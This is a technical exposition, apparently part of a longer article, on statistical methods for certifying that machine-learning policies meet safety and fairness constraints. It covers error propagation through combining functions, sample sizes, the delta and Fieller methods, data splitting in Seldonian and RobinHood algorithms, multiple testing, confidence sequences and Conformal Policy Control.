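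Henzinger and colleagues' lending experiment shows how many more observations a monitor can need when it has to divide. One monitor tracked the difference between two joint probabilities, such as the probability that the next applicant belongs to group A and gets a loan, and needed about 4 billion observations to reduce its margin from 1 to 0.1. Another tracked the difference between the groups' approval rates, which requires dividing by the probability of each group, and needed about a trillion for the same reduction. Both numbers are so large mainly because the decisions were not independent and Henzinger and colleagues used a very cautious limit on how long the dependence lasts. But the second monitor needed about 250 times as many observations under the same limit, a difference they attribute to division and interval arithmetic.

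### Machine-checked proofs

The soundness proof assumes that the software applies the rules correctly. A mistake like the one in the printed product rule would invalidate a certificate even though the proof is sound. Tristan, Tassarotti and colleagues (2020) note in *Verification of ML Systems via Reparameterization* that machine learning algorithms with formal guarantees often require complex analysis, and that implementing them leaves room for error. They propose ruling out such bugs with proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a mathematical proof. The Seldonian ML project's website, *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, lists machine-checked proofs of the safety and fairness guarantees among the research that Seldonian algorithms have prompted.

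A proof assistant would reject the printed product rule, because nobody could prove that the range it gives contains every possible product, but it would not detect a formula that misstates the user's requirement.

Developers without a machine-checked implementation can test each rule by generating random input intervals, drawing random values from them, and checking that every result falls within the output interval. This test would soon reveal the error in the printed product rule.

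## When estimation error carries through predictably, and how much data that takes

The new controller in the running example failed the exact binomial test by only about 0.002. More runs would narrow both confidence intervals, but the upper bound on g would fall at a predictable rate for some combining functions f and hardly move for others.

### A limit on how steep f is

Call the set of all combinations of values within the intervals the box. Suppose that anywhere in the box, changing base variable j by some amount changes f by at most Lj times that amount. This is a Lipschitz condition. If the estimate of each base variable is within εj of its true value, the estimate of g is within

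L1ε1 + ... + Lkεk

of the true g. In the running example, g = p_new − 0.9 p_cur, so the constants are 1 and 0.9. With 2,000 runs per controller, Hoeffding's margin is 0.0304 for each rate, and the total is 1.9 × 0.0304, or about 0.058. That is the whole distance between the estimate of −0.015 and the upper bound of +0.043.

Each εj shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the total does too. Sums, differences, absolute values, minima and maxima meet the condition with a constant of 1 for each input.

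Products of rates also meet it. As Vovk and Wang (2026), in *Confidence intervals for causal effects in sequential decision making*, prove, the error in a product of two numbers between 0 and 1 is at most the sum of the errors in the two numbers. They use this to bound causal effects, such as the probability of an episode if every patient received a large dose. Under suitable assumptions about what determined the doses, this probability equals

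Σ P(episode | large dose, z) P(z), summing over patient groups z.

With 2,000 patients in two groups, and 500 in each group on the large dose, Vovk and Wang's 95% interval extends about 0.21 to either side of the estimate. With four times the data, it would extend about 0.10.

Choosing smaller constants can achieve the same reduction without new data. The general rule gives every factor a constant of 1, but if a group makes up half the population, an error in that group's episode rate changes the answer by only about half the size of that error. Allowing for this narrows the interval to about 0.10 on each side at the original sample size. The interval's width also depends on how the user writes the formula, because the error in a is counted once in a(b + c) but twice in ab + ac.

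### The sample size for a given margin

Suppose the developer makes n runs for each of k base variables, every outcome lies between 0 and 1, and the formula needs only one end of each interval. With δ divided equally, Hoeffding's inequality gives every base variable the same error,

ε = √(ln(k/δ) / (2n)).

If the estimate of g is −m, the policy passes when (L1 + ... + Lk)ε is at most m. Solving for n gives

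n ≥ (L1 + ... + Lk)² ln(k/δ) / (2m²).

For the running example, this is 1.9² × ln 40 / (2 × 0.015²), or about 29,600 runs per controller. If a formula uses both ends of every interval, 2k replaces k.

With 29,600 runs, a controller whose true g is −0.015 has only about a 50% chance of passing, because about half of all samples of that size give a higher estimate. Four times as many runs, about 118,400, guarantee at least a 95% chance of passing for any pair of true rates with this margin. If the true rates are 3% and 5%, about 40,200 runs are enough, because the estimates vary much less than Hoeffding's inequality allows for.

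A steep formula does not by itself require more data. Multiplying g by 100 makes every constant and the margin 100 times larger, so n stays the same. Likewise, writing the running example as p_new/p_cur − 0.9 makes f about 20 times steeper near the estimates, but it also makes the estimated margin 20 times larger, raising it from 0.015 to 0.3.

### Policies with little or no margin

The formula divides by the square of the margin, so small margins require many more runs. If the new controller's true rate were 4.4%, g would be −0.001, and the formula would give about 6.7 million runs instead of 29,600.

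A policy whose g is exactly zero meets the constraint, but no amount of data can reliably certify it. For any valid test and any fixed number of runs with yes-or-no outcomes, the probability of passing is a polynomial in the true rates, so it changes continuously with them. A policy with g slightly above zero violates the constraint, so it passes with probability at most δ. Its rates can be arbitrarily close to those of the policy with g = 0, so that policy also passes with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, it fails at least 95% of the time, however many runs the developer makes.

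The same limit applies to tests that stop early. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) designs tests that compare two robot policies trial by trial, up to a maximum number of trials. The tests must keep the false-positive rate below a level chosen in advance and, subject to that, are built to have high power and need few trials. For any maximum, the test detects a small enough gap between the policies barely more often than random guessing would.

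A margin also gives some protection if the policy changes slightly after certification. *Safe Primal-Dual Optimization with a Single Smooth Constraint* (Usmanova and Levy, 2025) studies algorithms that must never try an unsafe setting while searching for a better one, and it assumes a starting point with a positive margin. If g changes by at most L per unit change in the policy's settings, every policy within a distance of m/(2L) of a policy with margin m has a margin of at least m/2. For example, if changing an insulin controller's setting by one unit changes g by at most 0.01, and the true margin is 0.015, the developer can move the setting by up to 0.75 units and keep at least half the margin. The developer has to get L from another source, because runs of a single policy contain no information about it.

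### Small denominators

The function 1/v has no Lipschitz constant over all positive v, because it becomes steeper without limit as v approaches zero. Suppose v is estimated as 0.02, with an error of up to 0.01. The estimate of 1/v is then 50, but the true value could be anywhere from about 33 to 100.

More data reduces the error in 1/v, but the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n only once the interval for v is narrow compared with its distance from zero. With Hoeffding's inequality at 97.5% confidence for each end, an interval for v from 0.01 to 0.03 takes about 18,400 runs and puts 1/v between 33.3 and 100. With 1.84 million runs, the interval is 0.019 to 0.021, and 1/v lies between 47.6 and 52.6. If v could be zero, the developer would not know in advance how close to zero the interval might end, so even 1.84 million runs could not guarantee a given precision for 1/v.

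Vovk and Wang restrict their results to formulas made of sums and products. They write that their methods run into more serious difficulties with causal effects that are ratios of such formulas.

A developer can sometimes avoid dividing by changing how the data are collected. Section one's example of an estimator for 1/B failed because the number of outcomes was fixed. *Online Learning of Noisy Data with Kernels* (2010) avoids this kind of impossibility result by using estimators that take a random number of samples. A simple way to estimate 1/v is to run the controller until the first episode and count the runs. The expected count is exactly 1/v, but each count is noisy, with a standard deviation of about 49 when v is 0.02. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply because the count has no upper limit.

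### Jumps

A hard threshold inside f violates the condition. Suppose the constraint limits the cost of using a controller, and the clinic must pay for extra nursing if the episode rate exceeds 4%. At 4%, the cost jumps by the price of the nursing. If the interval for the rate contains values on both sides of 4%, the range for the cost spans that full price, however narrow the interval is.

If the true rate is 3.99%, the upper end of the interval has to come within 0.0001 of it, which takes about 184 million runs with Hoeffding's inequality. If the true rate is exactly 4%, no number of runs is enough. The upper bound on g is still valid in both cases, so the jump causes refusals, not false certificates. Putting the estimated rate directly into the formula is riskier, because when the true rate is close to the threshold, the estimate falls on the wrong side nearly half the time.

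Thresholds inside a base variable are harmless. Whether a reading is below 70 mg/dL is a yes-or-no question with a sharp cut-off, but f receives only the average of the answers. If the requirement is that the rate p be at most 4%, the user should write it as p − 0.04 ≤ 0, whose left side has a slope of 1, rather than use a function that switches from 0 to 1 at 4%.

### Bounding g without the box

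The delta method avoids the box by estimating the sampling error of g itself. It replaces f with a straight-line approximation near the estimates and treats the estimate of g as normally distributed. If the base variables come from independent samples, the standard error of g is

s_g = √(d1² s1² + ... + dk² sk²),

where sj is the standard error of the estimate of base variable j and dj is the slope of f in that variable. Correlated estimates add covariance terms. At δ = 0.05, the upper bound is the estimate of g plus 1.645 s_g.

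In the running example, the standard errors are 0.0038 for p_new and 0.0049 for p_cur, and the slopes are 1 and −0.9. So s_g is about 0.0058, and

U = −0.015 + 1.645 × 0.0058 ≈ −0.005.

The new controller now passes on the same data that it failed on before. The formula for g is already linear, so the only approximation here is the normal distribution.

A box built from the same bell-curve approximation gives an upper bound of +0.001, so the controller fails. The box adds the two errors, as the separate intervals did for the 80% rule, and divides δ between two intervals, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 1.96. The difference between the methods grows with the number of base variables. For a sum of ten equally noisy variables, the box needs about 25 times as many runs as the delta method.

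A joint confidence region is a compromise that replaces the rectangle of possible values for p_new and p_cur with an ellipse that contains the true pair with 95% probability. The ellipse leaves out the rectangle's corners, where both estimates would have to be badly wrong at once. The largest value of g on the ellipse is the estimate plus 2.45 s_g, or about −0.001, so the controller just passes. Like the rectangle, the ellipse supports any number of formulas with a single δ and does not need f to be smooth. But finding the largest value of a complicated f on an ellipse is harder than interval arithmetic, and the region still depends on the bell-curve approximation.

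### Pairs of runs

For a linear constraint, the developer can avoid both the box and the bell curve. Pair the first run of the new controller with the first run of the current one, the second with the second, and so on. Each pair gives one number,

D = X_new − 0.9 X_cur,

where X is 1 if the run contains an episode and 0 if not. The expected value of D is g, and D always lies between −0.9 and 1. Gaffke's interval then applies directly to D. In the running example its 95% upper bound is about −0.005, almost the same as the delta method's. The developer must fix the pairing before seeing the outcomes. With equal numbers of runs, pairing discards nothing, unlike in the example of 900 men and 100 women.

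In a simulator, the developer can tighten the bound by giving both controllers the same virtual patient and meals, so that a difficult day is difficult for both. Suppose both runs contain an episode in 40 of the 2,000 pairs, compared with about 3 expected if the runs were independent. The variance of D then falls by about half, and the upper bound falls to about −0.008.

### How many runs each method needs

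The table assumes true rates of 3% and 5%. The third column gives the number of runs per controller at which the upper bound on g reaches zero if the observed rates equal the true ones. With that many runs, a developer passes only about half the time, so the last column gives the number needed to pass 95% of the time.

| Method | Valid at every sample size? | Runs for a bound of zero | Runs to pass 95% of the time |
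|---|---|---|---|
| Box, Hoeffding | Yes | 29,600 | 40,200 |
| Box, exact binomial | Yes | 2,450 | 6,000 |
| Box, normal approximation | No | 2,300 | 5,800 |
| Joint region, normal approximation | No | 1,800 | 5,000 |
| Independent pairs, Gaffke | Yes | 950 | 3,400 |
| Delta method | No | 810 | 3,300 |

Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the exact interval saves the most runs, and the result is still valid. Giving up the box saves the next most. Giving up the strict guarantee saves little in this example, about 6% of the runs if the developer keeps the box and about 15% with pairs. Pairs that share the same patients and meals, as above, would need only about 410 runs per controller by the normal approximation.

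With 2,000 runs per controller, the delta method would certify this controller about 83% of the time, so the sample in the running example was typical for that method.

### Fieller's interval for ratios

Division makes the delta method less accurate, because a straight line approximates 1/v poorly when v is small. Edgar Fieller's method instead tests possible values of the ratio one at a time. To test whether p_new/p_cur could be as large as r, it computes an upper bound on p_new − r p_cur and rules out r if the bound is below zero. The upper limit for the ratio is the smallest value above which every r is ruled out.

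In the running example, the 95% upper limit for the ratio is 0.777 by Fieller's method and 0.758 by the delta method, both below 0.9. Fieller's limit is higher because it allows for the larger errors in the ratio that occur when p_cur is lower than its estimate. Fieller's result must agree with the result for the linear form, because both use the same calculation to test r = 0.9.

The two methods differ more when the denominator is small. Suppose the current controller had 2 episodes in 2,000 runs and the new one had 1. The delta method still gives a finite upper limit, about 1.5. Fieller's method gives no finite limit, because the current controller's true rate could be zero, within sampling error, and the ratio could then be arbitrarily large. With so few episodes the bell curve is unreliable for both methods, but an infinite limit cannot lead to a false certificate.

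### Kinks

An absolute value has a kink at zero, and a maximum has one where its two inputs are equal. These kinks affect estimates and approximations, but not the box.

If two groups have the same true approval rate, their sample rates still differ by chance, so the absolute difference between them is positive on average. Its expected value is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard error of the difference. With 500 people in each group and a true rate of 50% in both, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, so the measured gap averages 2.5 points even though the true gap is zero.

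The bias is larger with many small groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that all the common measures they examined overstate the disparity between groups. If a model is 80% accurate in each of 100 groups, and its accuracy is estimated from 50 people per group, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates will average about 28 percentage points. A developer who relied on such estimates could make the model less accurate to remove a disparity that doesn't exist.

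At a kink, the estimate of g does not follow a bell curve even in very large samples. Rajkumar (2022), in *Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators*, simulated a million data points split equally between two groups and estimated the ratio of the lower success rate to the higher. When the true rates were 5% and 10%, the estimated ratio followed a bell curve. When both were 10%, its distribution was sharply skewed because the estimated ratio cannot exceed 1.

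The standard bootstrap does not solve this problem. *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* (Fang and Santos, 2014) proved that when the estimates of the base variables are approximately normal, the standard bootstrap gives the right distribution for large samples if and only if f is differentiable at the true values. The absolute value of a mean is not differentiable when the mean is zero, and the larger of two means is not differentiable when they are equal. Resampling reproduces the noise in the base variables but not how f responds to that noise at a kink. Fang and Santos estimate that response separately and apply it to the resampled noise.

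How much a kink matters depends on where it is. In the demographic parity constraint, the kink is at a difference of zero, and the limit is 0.15. A certificate is false only if the true difference is above 0.15, where the function is smooth, so the kink hardly matters with reasonably large samples.

A kink on the limit itself is more serious. Suppose a policy has to meet only one of two conditions, so that g = min{g1, g2}, and it barely violates both. Assume the two estimates are independent and have equal standard errors. The delta method uses the lower estimate, adds 1.645 standard errors, and passes the policy if the total is at most zero. Each estimate is low enough for this in 5% of samples, so the policy passes in 9.75% of samples (1 − 0.95²), almost twice the permitted rate. The box divides δ between the two estimates and passes the policy in 4.9% of samples.

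With a maximum, the error is in the opposite direction. A policy that must meet both conditions passes only if both bounds are at most zero. If it violates either condition, it passes that condition's test, and therefore both tests, with probability at most δ, so the developer can test each condition at level δ without splitting δ between them. An absolute value is also a maximum, since |a − b| ≤ 0.15 means that a − b ≤ 0.15 and b − a ≤ 0.15. The developer can therefore replace the demographic parity constraint with two linear ones and bound each directly.

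Rajkumar's remedy is to round off the kink. He replaces the maximum with

(1/κ) ln(e^(κa) + e^(κb)),

which is smooth and approaches the true maximum as κ grows, and he treats the minimum in the same way. To keep the distribution close to a bell curve, κ must grow more slowly than √N, where N is the number of data points. Smoothing changes the quantity being estimated. For two groups with rates of 10%, the true ratio is 1, but the smoothed ratio is about 0.99 with κ = 1,000 and 0.87 with κ = 100. The smoothed ratio is never above the true one, so a policy whose smoothed ratio is at least 0.8 also meets the 80% rule.

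Rajkumar's own test of the 80% rule has the opposite burden of proof from a safety test. It treats the ratio as at least 0.8 unless the data strongly indicate that it is lower. With a small sample, it would therefore usually fail to flag an unfair policy, whereas a safety test would not certify that policy.

### Flat spots

The usual error estimates can also fail for a smooth f if its slope is zero at the true values. For example, if f is v² and the true v is zero, the delta method multiplies the standard error of v by a slope of zero and gives a margin of zero, although the estimate of v² is almost always above zero. *Inference on Functionals under First Order Degeneracy* (2019) points out that the standard bootstrap fails in such cases even though f is differentiable.

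The variance of a model's accuracy across groups is flat in this way when every group has the same accuracy. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people, each with a true group accuracy of 80%, so the true variance was zero. They computed 95% bootstrap intervals for 1,000 simulated data sets, and none contained zero. Subtracting the expected sampling noise from the estimate did not help, because resampling adds a second layer of noise. When they subtracted both layers, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero.

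The uncorrected intervals also did poorly when the groups differed, with accuracies spread evenly from 10% to 90%. They contained the true variance 15% of the time, compared with 68% for intervals with one correction and 95% for intervals with both. The slope is not zero in this case, so the failure comes from the upward bias that arises with many small groups. On census income data, the uncorrected intervals indicated that a model's true-positive rate differed between racial groups and between age groups, but the intervals with both corrections included zero.

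### Strict or approximate guarantees

The box is valid at every sample size if its intervals are, and the user does not need to check for kinks, flat spots or small denominators, since these can only make the bound too high. But the delta method needs less data, which matters when each data point is a day of a patient's life and a refusal to certify keeps a worse controller in use.

The delta method's weakness is that users rarely know how far its actual error probability is from the nominal one. The Berry–Esseen inequality limits how far the distribution of an average can be from a bell curve, but the limit is loose. In the running example, it allows a discrepancy of almost 4 percentage points, so a nominal 5% error probability could be close to 9%, before counting error in the estimated variance. A more precise approximation suggests that the actual error probability is within about 0.1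 percentage points of 5%, because there are 60 and 100 episodes and the skewness of the two rates largely cancels out. The delta method would not be reliable with only 3 and 5 episodes.

*Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling* (2012) gives a strict method based on the Berry–Esseen inequality. The method computes a reliable upper bound on the variance from a first sample, then uses the inequality to choose a second sample large enough for the promised accuracy. The guarantee still needs an assumption about the distribution of the outcomes. The paper does not assume a fixed limit on the variance, because a method that works for an outcome measured in minutes should also work when it is measured in seconds.

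Recent algorithms still use approximate bounds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) presents HC-RLHF, an algorithm for training language models on human judgments. Its safety test uses a Student's t bound. The paper states the assumption behind this bound and notes that the proof also works with any valid upper bound on a mean.

If the samples are independent and of similar size, and the constraint is linear or can be split into linear conditions that must all hold, the delta method's approximation is hard to justify because the user can use pairs and Gaffke's interval instead. The box is safer for formulas that cannot be split this way. The delta method is most useful when the formula is smooth near its limit, the data set has dozens of events for every base variable, and the developer cannot collect the two or three times as many runs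 that the box would need.

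## Choosing a policy and testing it without reusing the evidence

Every bound so far assumed that the developer fixed the policy before looking at the data. A learning algorithm compares many policies on the data and keeps the one that looks best. If the developer then computes the bound on the same data, the bound is no longer valid.

### The best-looking of 100 candidates

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 labelled records and wants a classifier with an error rate of at most 4%. With the exact binomial bound at δ = 0.05, a classifier passes if it makes at most 65 errors. A classifier with a true error rate just above 4% passes about 4.6% of the time, which is within the 5% allowed, so the test works for a single classifier chosen in advance.

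Suppose an algorithm tries 100 classifiers, all with true error rates just above 4%, and their errors are independent. The probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.954¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The classifier with the fewest errors makes about 59 on average, a sample error rate just under 3%. If all 100 had a true error rate of 4.2%, a single classifier would pass only 1.7% of the time, but the one with the fewest errors would still pass about 82% of the time.

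Classifiers tested on the same records tend to make similar errors, which lowers these figures. But an algorithm that adjusts numerical weights may compare far more than 100 policies.

### Candidate selection and the safety test

The standard remedy, as UMass Amherst describes it, is to split the data into two parts. The algorithm uses the first part, the candidate data, to choose one policy. It then uses the second part, the safety data, to compute the upper bound for that policy, and returns the policy if the bound is at most zero. Because the safety data played no role in the choice, the bound is as valid as for a policy fixed in advance, whatever method the algorithm used to find the candidate.

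An algorithm that simply picked the best performer would often fail the safety test, so the search also predicts the result of the test. For a constraint with unbiased estimates of g, it considers only policies for which

ḡ₁ + 2 t s₁/√n₂ ≤ 0.

Here ḡ₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the estimates on the candidate data, n₂ is the number of safety data points, and t is the quantile from Student's t distribution. The safety test uses the same formula without the factor of 2, and with the mean and standard deviation of the safety data. When there are several base variables, RobinHood doubles each one's margin during the search.

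UMass Amherst calls the doubling a hack. Without it, the search tends to choose a policy whose predicted bound is barely below zero. Such a policy passes only about half the time even if the estimate of g is exactly right, because the safety data's average is as likely to be above the true g as below it. With the doubled margin and δ = 0.05, a policy whose estimate is exactly right passes about 95% of the time.

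However, the estimate is usually too optimistic, because the search favours policies that happened to do well on the candidate data. The doubled margin depends on the amount of safety data, even though the error in the estimate depends on the amount of candidate data. If the candidate data are a fifth of the total, the extra margin covers only about 0.8 standard errors of the estimate.

The algorithm in the RobinHood paper by Metevier and colleagues inflates the bounds during the search but not in the final test. Inflation helps the search avoid candidates that are likely to fail the test. The test is valid without it, and inflating the bounds there would only cause more refusals.

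### How much data to hold back

Thomas and colleagues' regression algorithm used 20% of the data for the search and 80% for the safety test, while RobinHood used 40% and 60%. In the hospital example, a classifier with a true error rate of 3% passes the safety test about 65% of the time with 1,600 safety records, but about 47% of the time with 1,000. With too few records for the search, the algorithm may not find such a classifier.

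The best way to split the data between the search and the safety test is an open problem. UMass Amherst suggests letting the search take more data from the safety set until the gain from a better candidate no longer justifies the wider bound. The guarantee would still hold as long as the search never used the records left for the test.

Reusing data may not help even when the certificate would stay valid. *Available Guardrails* (2026) certifies systems that answer only some of the cases they receive. Before certification, its planner builds candidate systems on half of its planning data and chooses among them on the other half. In an ablation, the planner instead chose among the same candidates using all the planning data. The median change in the share of cases answered was zero and the mean change was slightly negative, because the candidates looked better than they were on the data used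 to build them.

### Interpreting a refusal

No Solution Found means only that one candidate's bound was above zero on the safety data. The candidate may violate the constraint, or meet it by a margin too small to show with the available data. Another policy might have passed, or the user's constraints may conflict. UMass Amherst lists reporting the reason for this result as an open problem.

If the estimate of g is well below zero but the bound is above zero, more data would probably help, and the sample-size formula from the previous section indicates how much. If the estimate is above zero, the developer probably needs another candidate.

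Metevier and colleagues proved that RobinHood's probability of returning a solution approaches 1 as the data grow, provided that some policy meets the constraint with a margin and several technical conditions hold. A reviewer thought it was a very strong assumption that such a policy exists. If RobinHood still returns no solution on very large data sets, there may be no such policy, or the search may be missing policies that would pass.

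Thomas and colleagues argue that users should not drop the constraint when data are scarce, but mention a weaker guarantee as an alternative. The algorithm would avoid only policies that an outsider could show, with high confidence and from the same data, to violate the constraint. With a small sample, this rule would allow almost any policy.

### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues tested the procedure on the records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The algorithms used nine entrance exam scores to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4. The constraint allowed the mean prediction errors for men and women to differ by at most 0.05 points. They set δ = 0.05 and used a t bound.

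| Method | Mean error for women minus mean error for men |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Linear regression with a penalty, weight 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Linear regression with a penalty, weight 1 | −0.04 |
| Seldonian regression | 0.03 |

A negative number means the model underrated women relative to men. With the heavier penalty, the model met the limit on average, but Thomas and colleagues concluded from the variation between trials that it exceeded the limit more than 5% of the time. The Seldonian algorithm's predictions were slightly less accurate overall than those of the standard methods.

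The Seldonian algorithm returned a solution in all 43,303 trials. But each trial trained on every student except one, so any two training sets were almost identical. The trials are therefore closer to one experiment than to 43,303 independent ones, and they are weak evidence of how often the algorithm would violate the constraint on new data sets.

A second experiment provides better evidence. The algorithms predicted whether a student's average would be at least 3.0. They were tested under each of five definitions of fairness, with 250 trials for each amount of training data. Two Seldonian algorithms, one using Hoeffding's inequality and the other using the t bound, each violated the constraint in fewer than 5% of trials for every definition. Standard classifiers usually violated it at all sample sizes. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints often returned unfair models when trained on small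 samples, even under the definitions of fairness they were designed for.

The Seldonian algorithms sometimes returned few solutions or less accurate ones when they had little data. With enough data, they returned solutions consistently and were about as accurate as the best alternatives.

### RobinHood's three applications

In RobinHood's tutoring study, people learned an invented mathematical operation from one of three tutorials and then answered ten questions. One tutorial gave men a clear definition and women a wrong one. The data came from 1,403 women and 1,178 men and were reweighted to represent an 80% male population, so a policy could achieve a good average score with the tutorial that misled women.

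Here and in the other two applications, loan approval and predicting repeat offending, RobinHood kept its violation rate within the accepted level and returned solutions once it had a reasonable amount of data. The accepted level was 5% in a loan experiment under the 80% rule.

Another loan experiment limited the gap in approval rates to 23 percentage points and used training sets of 90 to 400 applicants. It was a weak test of the guarantee because the policies that earned the most also met the constraint, so algorithms without a guarantee soon returned fair policies too. The experiment also had only 50 trials, and even 50 trials without a violation would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%.

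A reviewer noticed a similar pattern in the paper's main figures, where the other algorithms' failure rates approached RobinHood's as training sets grew. A safety test makes the most difference on small samples, which is also where it most often rejects the candidate policy.

### Are such methods too conservative?

*Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* criticizes RobinHood as too conservative and hard to scale. To support this, it compares RobinHood with a new method on data about 1,876 people's drug use. The policy chose one of four categories for each person and earned a reward of 1 if the choice was correct. With a limit of 0.03 on the difference in average reward between two education groups, RobinHood earned 0.137 on average and the new method earned 0.521. The two methods were much closer on census data from 48,759 people, with a limit of 0.07 between men and women. RobinHood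 earned 0.757 there and the new method earned 0.801.

The fairness limit alone cannot explain a reward of 0.137. Random choice among the four categories earned about 0.25 on the drug data, with a difference of only 0.006 between the groups. A more likely cause is RobinHood's search, which ignores the reward and tries only to lower a candidate's bound as long as that bound is above the limit. This can favor a policy that is wrong about nearly everybody, because such a policy treats the groups almost equally.

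The comparison also held the two methods to different standards. The new method enforces the limit through a penalty that it adjusts during training, without a final test. Its average disparity exceeded the limit in 6 of 15 settings, and RobinHood's did in 5. RobinHood's result is surprising because the algorithm should rarely return a policy that violates the limit. The paper describes the bound RobinHood uses in its search but mentions neither a final test on separate data nor refusals to return a policy, so the experiment may have measured only the search.

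The objection about scale applies to RobinHood's trial-and-error search, which a developer can replace. The regression algorithm by Thomas and colleagues uses gradient descent, the usual method for training large models. A developer could also train a policy with the new method on the candidate data and then give it a safety test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies candidate selection and a safety test to language models. But replacing the search does not reduce the amount of safety data that the bound requires.

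### After a failed test

A developer whose candidate fails the safety test will want to adjust it and try again. UMass Amherst warns that the next safety test must use entirely new data. The developer now knows how the first candidate did on the old safety data, and that knowledge influences the choice of the next candidate. The developer can add the old safety data to the candidate data for the next search.

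Fresh data keep each test valid, but the chance of at least one false pass still grows with the number of attempts. With ten tests at δ = 0.05, each on new data and each of a policy just over the limit, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. To keep that chance at or below 5% for the whole series, a developer can allow an error probability of 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and so on, halving it each time.

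### Testing several candidates at once

If there are only a few candidates, the developer can test all of them on the whole data set and correct for the number of tests. The insulin experiment did this for its 27 rectangles. With 100 candidates, the simplest correction allows each test an error probability of δ/100. To pass in the hospital example, a classifier can then make at most 52 errors instead of 65, and one with a true error rate of 3% passes about 16% of the time instead of 77%.

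Learn Then Test, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues, is a general procedure for certifying candidate policies. For each candidate, it computes a p-value, an upper bound on the probability of seeing results at least this good if the candidate violated the constraint. It then corrects for testing multiple candidates, so that the probability of certifying even one that violates the constraint is at most δ. The developer can deploy any certified candidate, including the one that performs best on the same data.

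Holm's correction loses less power than testing every policy at level δ/K. It compares the smallest of K p-values with δ/K, the next with δ/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *StepCOPS* (2026) uses it with exact binomial tests to certify minimum scores for several policies, then deploys the policy with the highest certified minimum.

If the developer can order the candidates in advance, from most cautious to most ambitious, they don't need to divide δ among the tests. The developer tests each candidate at the full δ and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a violating policy only if it passes the first violating policy in the list, which happens with probability at most δ. However, one unlucky failure early in the list ends the procedure.

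These corrections require a list of candidates fixed before the test. Searches over continuous settings usually need to split the data instead. *SNPL* (2025) presents an alternative that learns and evaluates policies at the same time. One version has an asymptotic safety guarantee, meaning that it holds in the limit of large samples. The paper's data-splitting baseline returns to the existing policy if any safety bound fails on the test data.

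### Checking repeatedly

Checking one policy repeatedly causes the same problem as testing many candidates. If a developer computes an ordinary 97.5% upper bound on an episode rate at ten equally spaced points during data collection, each bound has a 2.5% chance of being too low, but the chance that at least one is too low is about 10%. A developer who stops at the first favourable bound takes on this larger risk.

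A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that stay valid however often the developer looks at the data. Some of the fairness monitors described earlier use one. The betting method from the section on bounding base variables also provides one, because Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever wrongly ruling out the true rate during the game to 1 in 40.

If the new controller in the running example caused episodes at a steady rate of 3%, the gambler betting against a rate of 4.5% with λ = 0.35 would reach the required 40 units after about 1,250 runs. The developer could then stop before the planned 2,000 runs and rule out 4.5% with 97.5% confidence.

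Confidence sequences also allow the developer to continue testing after an unfavourable result, adding runs of the same policy until the bound falls below the limit. A developer who replaces the policy in response to those runs cannot count them as evidence for the new one. The same method allows continued checking after deployment. Developers must choose this method at the start, because switching to it after a failed ordinary test would give the policy a second chance to pass.

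### Conformal Policy Control

Instead of accepting or rejecting a new policy, a developer can limit how far it departs from an old one. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from a safe policy π0, whose true risk is assumed to be within the user's tolerance, and an optimised policy π1, whose risk is unknown. They combine the two by limiting how much more likely an action can become:

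π(a | x) ∝ min{π1(a | x), β π0(a | x)}.

As β increases, the combined policy changes from the safe policy to the optimised one. In the earlier two-dose example, the current controller gives large doses 20% of the time and the new one gives them 50% of the time. A combined policy with β = 1.5 gives them 37.5% of the time. Its episode rate is 5%, between the current controller's 3.6% and the new one's 6%.

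To choose β, the method reweights the safe policy's data by importance sampling. Starting from a cautious value, it raises β as long as

w_max B + Σ wi li ≤ τ.

Here τ is the user's risk tolerance, l_i is the loss at data point i, and B is the largest possible loss. The weights, including w_max, add up to 1. The first term assigns the next, unseen case the loss B and the largest weight. The search stops at the first β that fails, even if a larger one would pass.

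This procedure allows for the choice of β without a separate test set. Prinster and colleagues proved that the expected loss is at most

τ + max(τ, B − τ) ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one data point were replaced. The proof uses exact weights, which are too expensive to compute in practice, so the method approximates them.

The guarantee limits the expected loss over both data sets and new cases. With a tolerance of 4% and ε close to zero, the method could return a harmless policy on 90% of data sets and a policy that causes harm in 40% of cases on the other 10%. A Seldonian algorithm with δ = 0.05 could return a policy that violates the 4% limit on at most 5% of data sets. But those policies could cause harm in every case, so the algorithm's expected harm rate could be as high as 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 100%, or 8.8%. Neither guarantee implies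 the other. A developer who will deploy only one policy from one data set will usually care more about the high-probability guarantee.

In the first of three main experiments, Prinster and colleagues used a related method to choose a confidence threshold for removing doubtful claims from a language model's medical answers. The share of false claims among those that remained was at or below the target at every level tested, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. Learn Then Test removed more true claims, which Prinster and colleagues attribute to its stricter, high-probability guarantee.

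The second experiment used policy control to choose training examples for regression models on three data sets. The method kept the violation rate at its 20% target while prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the constraint.

In the third, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial test problem modelled on protein design. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences rose above 80%. Moderate control, with a tolerance above 60%, slightly improved the best results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on infeasible sequences. Such a high tolerance is reasonable here because a violation only wastes an attempt, but it would not be if a violation could harm a patient.

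The method also handles a narrower range of constraints than a formula over base variables can express. It limits the average of a single loss, so a user could cap the episode rate directly but could not enter the 80% rule as a ratio of two estimated rates.

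## Constraints on whole trajectories, checked across environments

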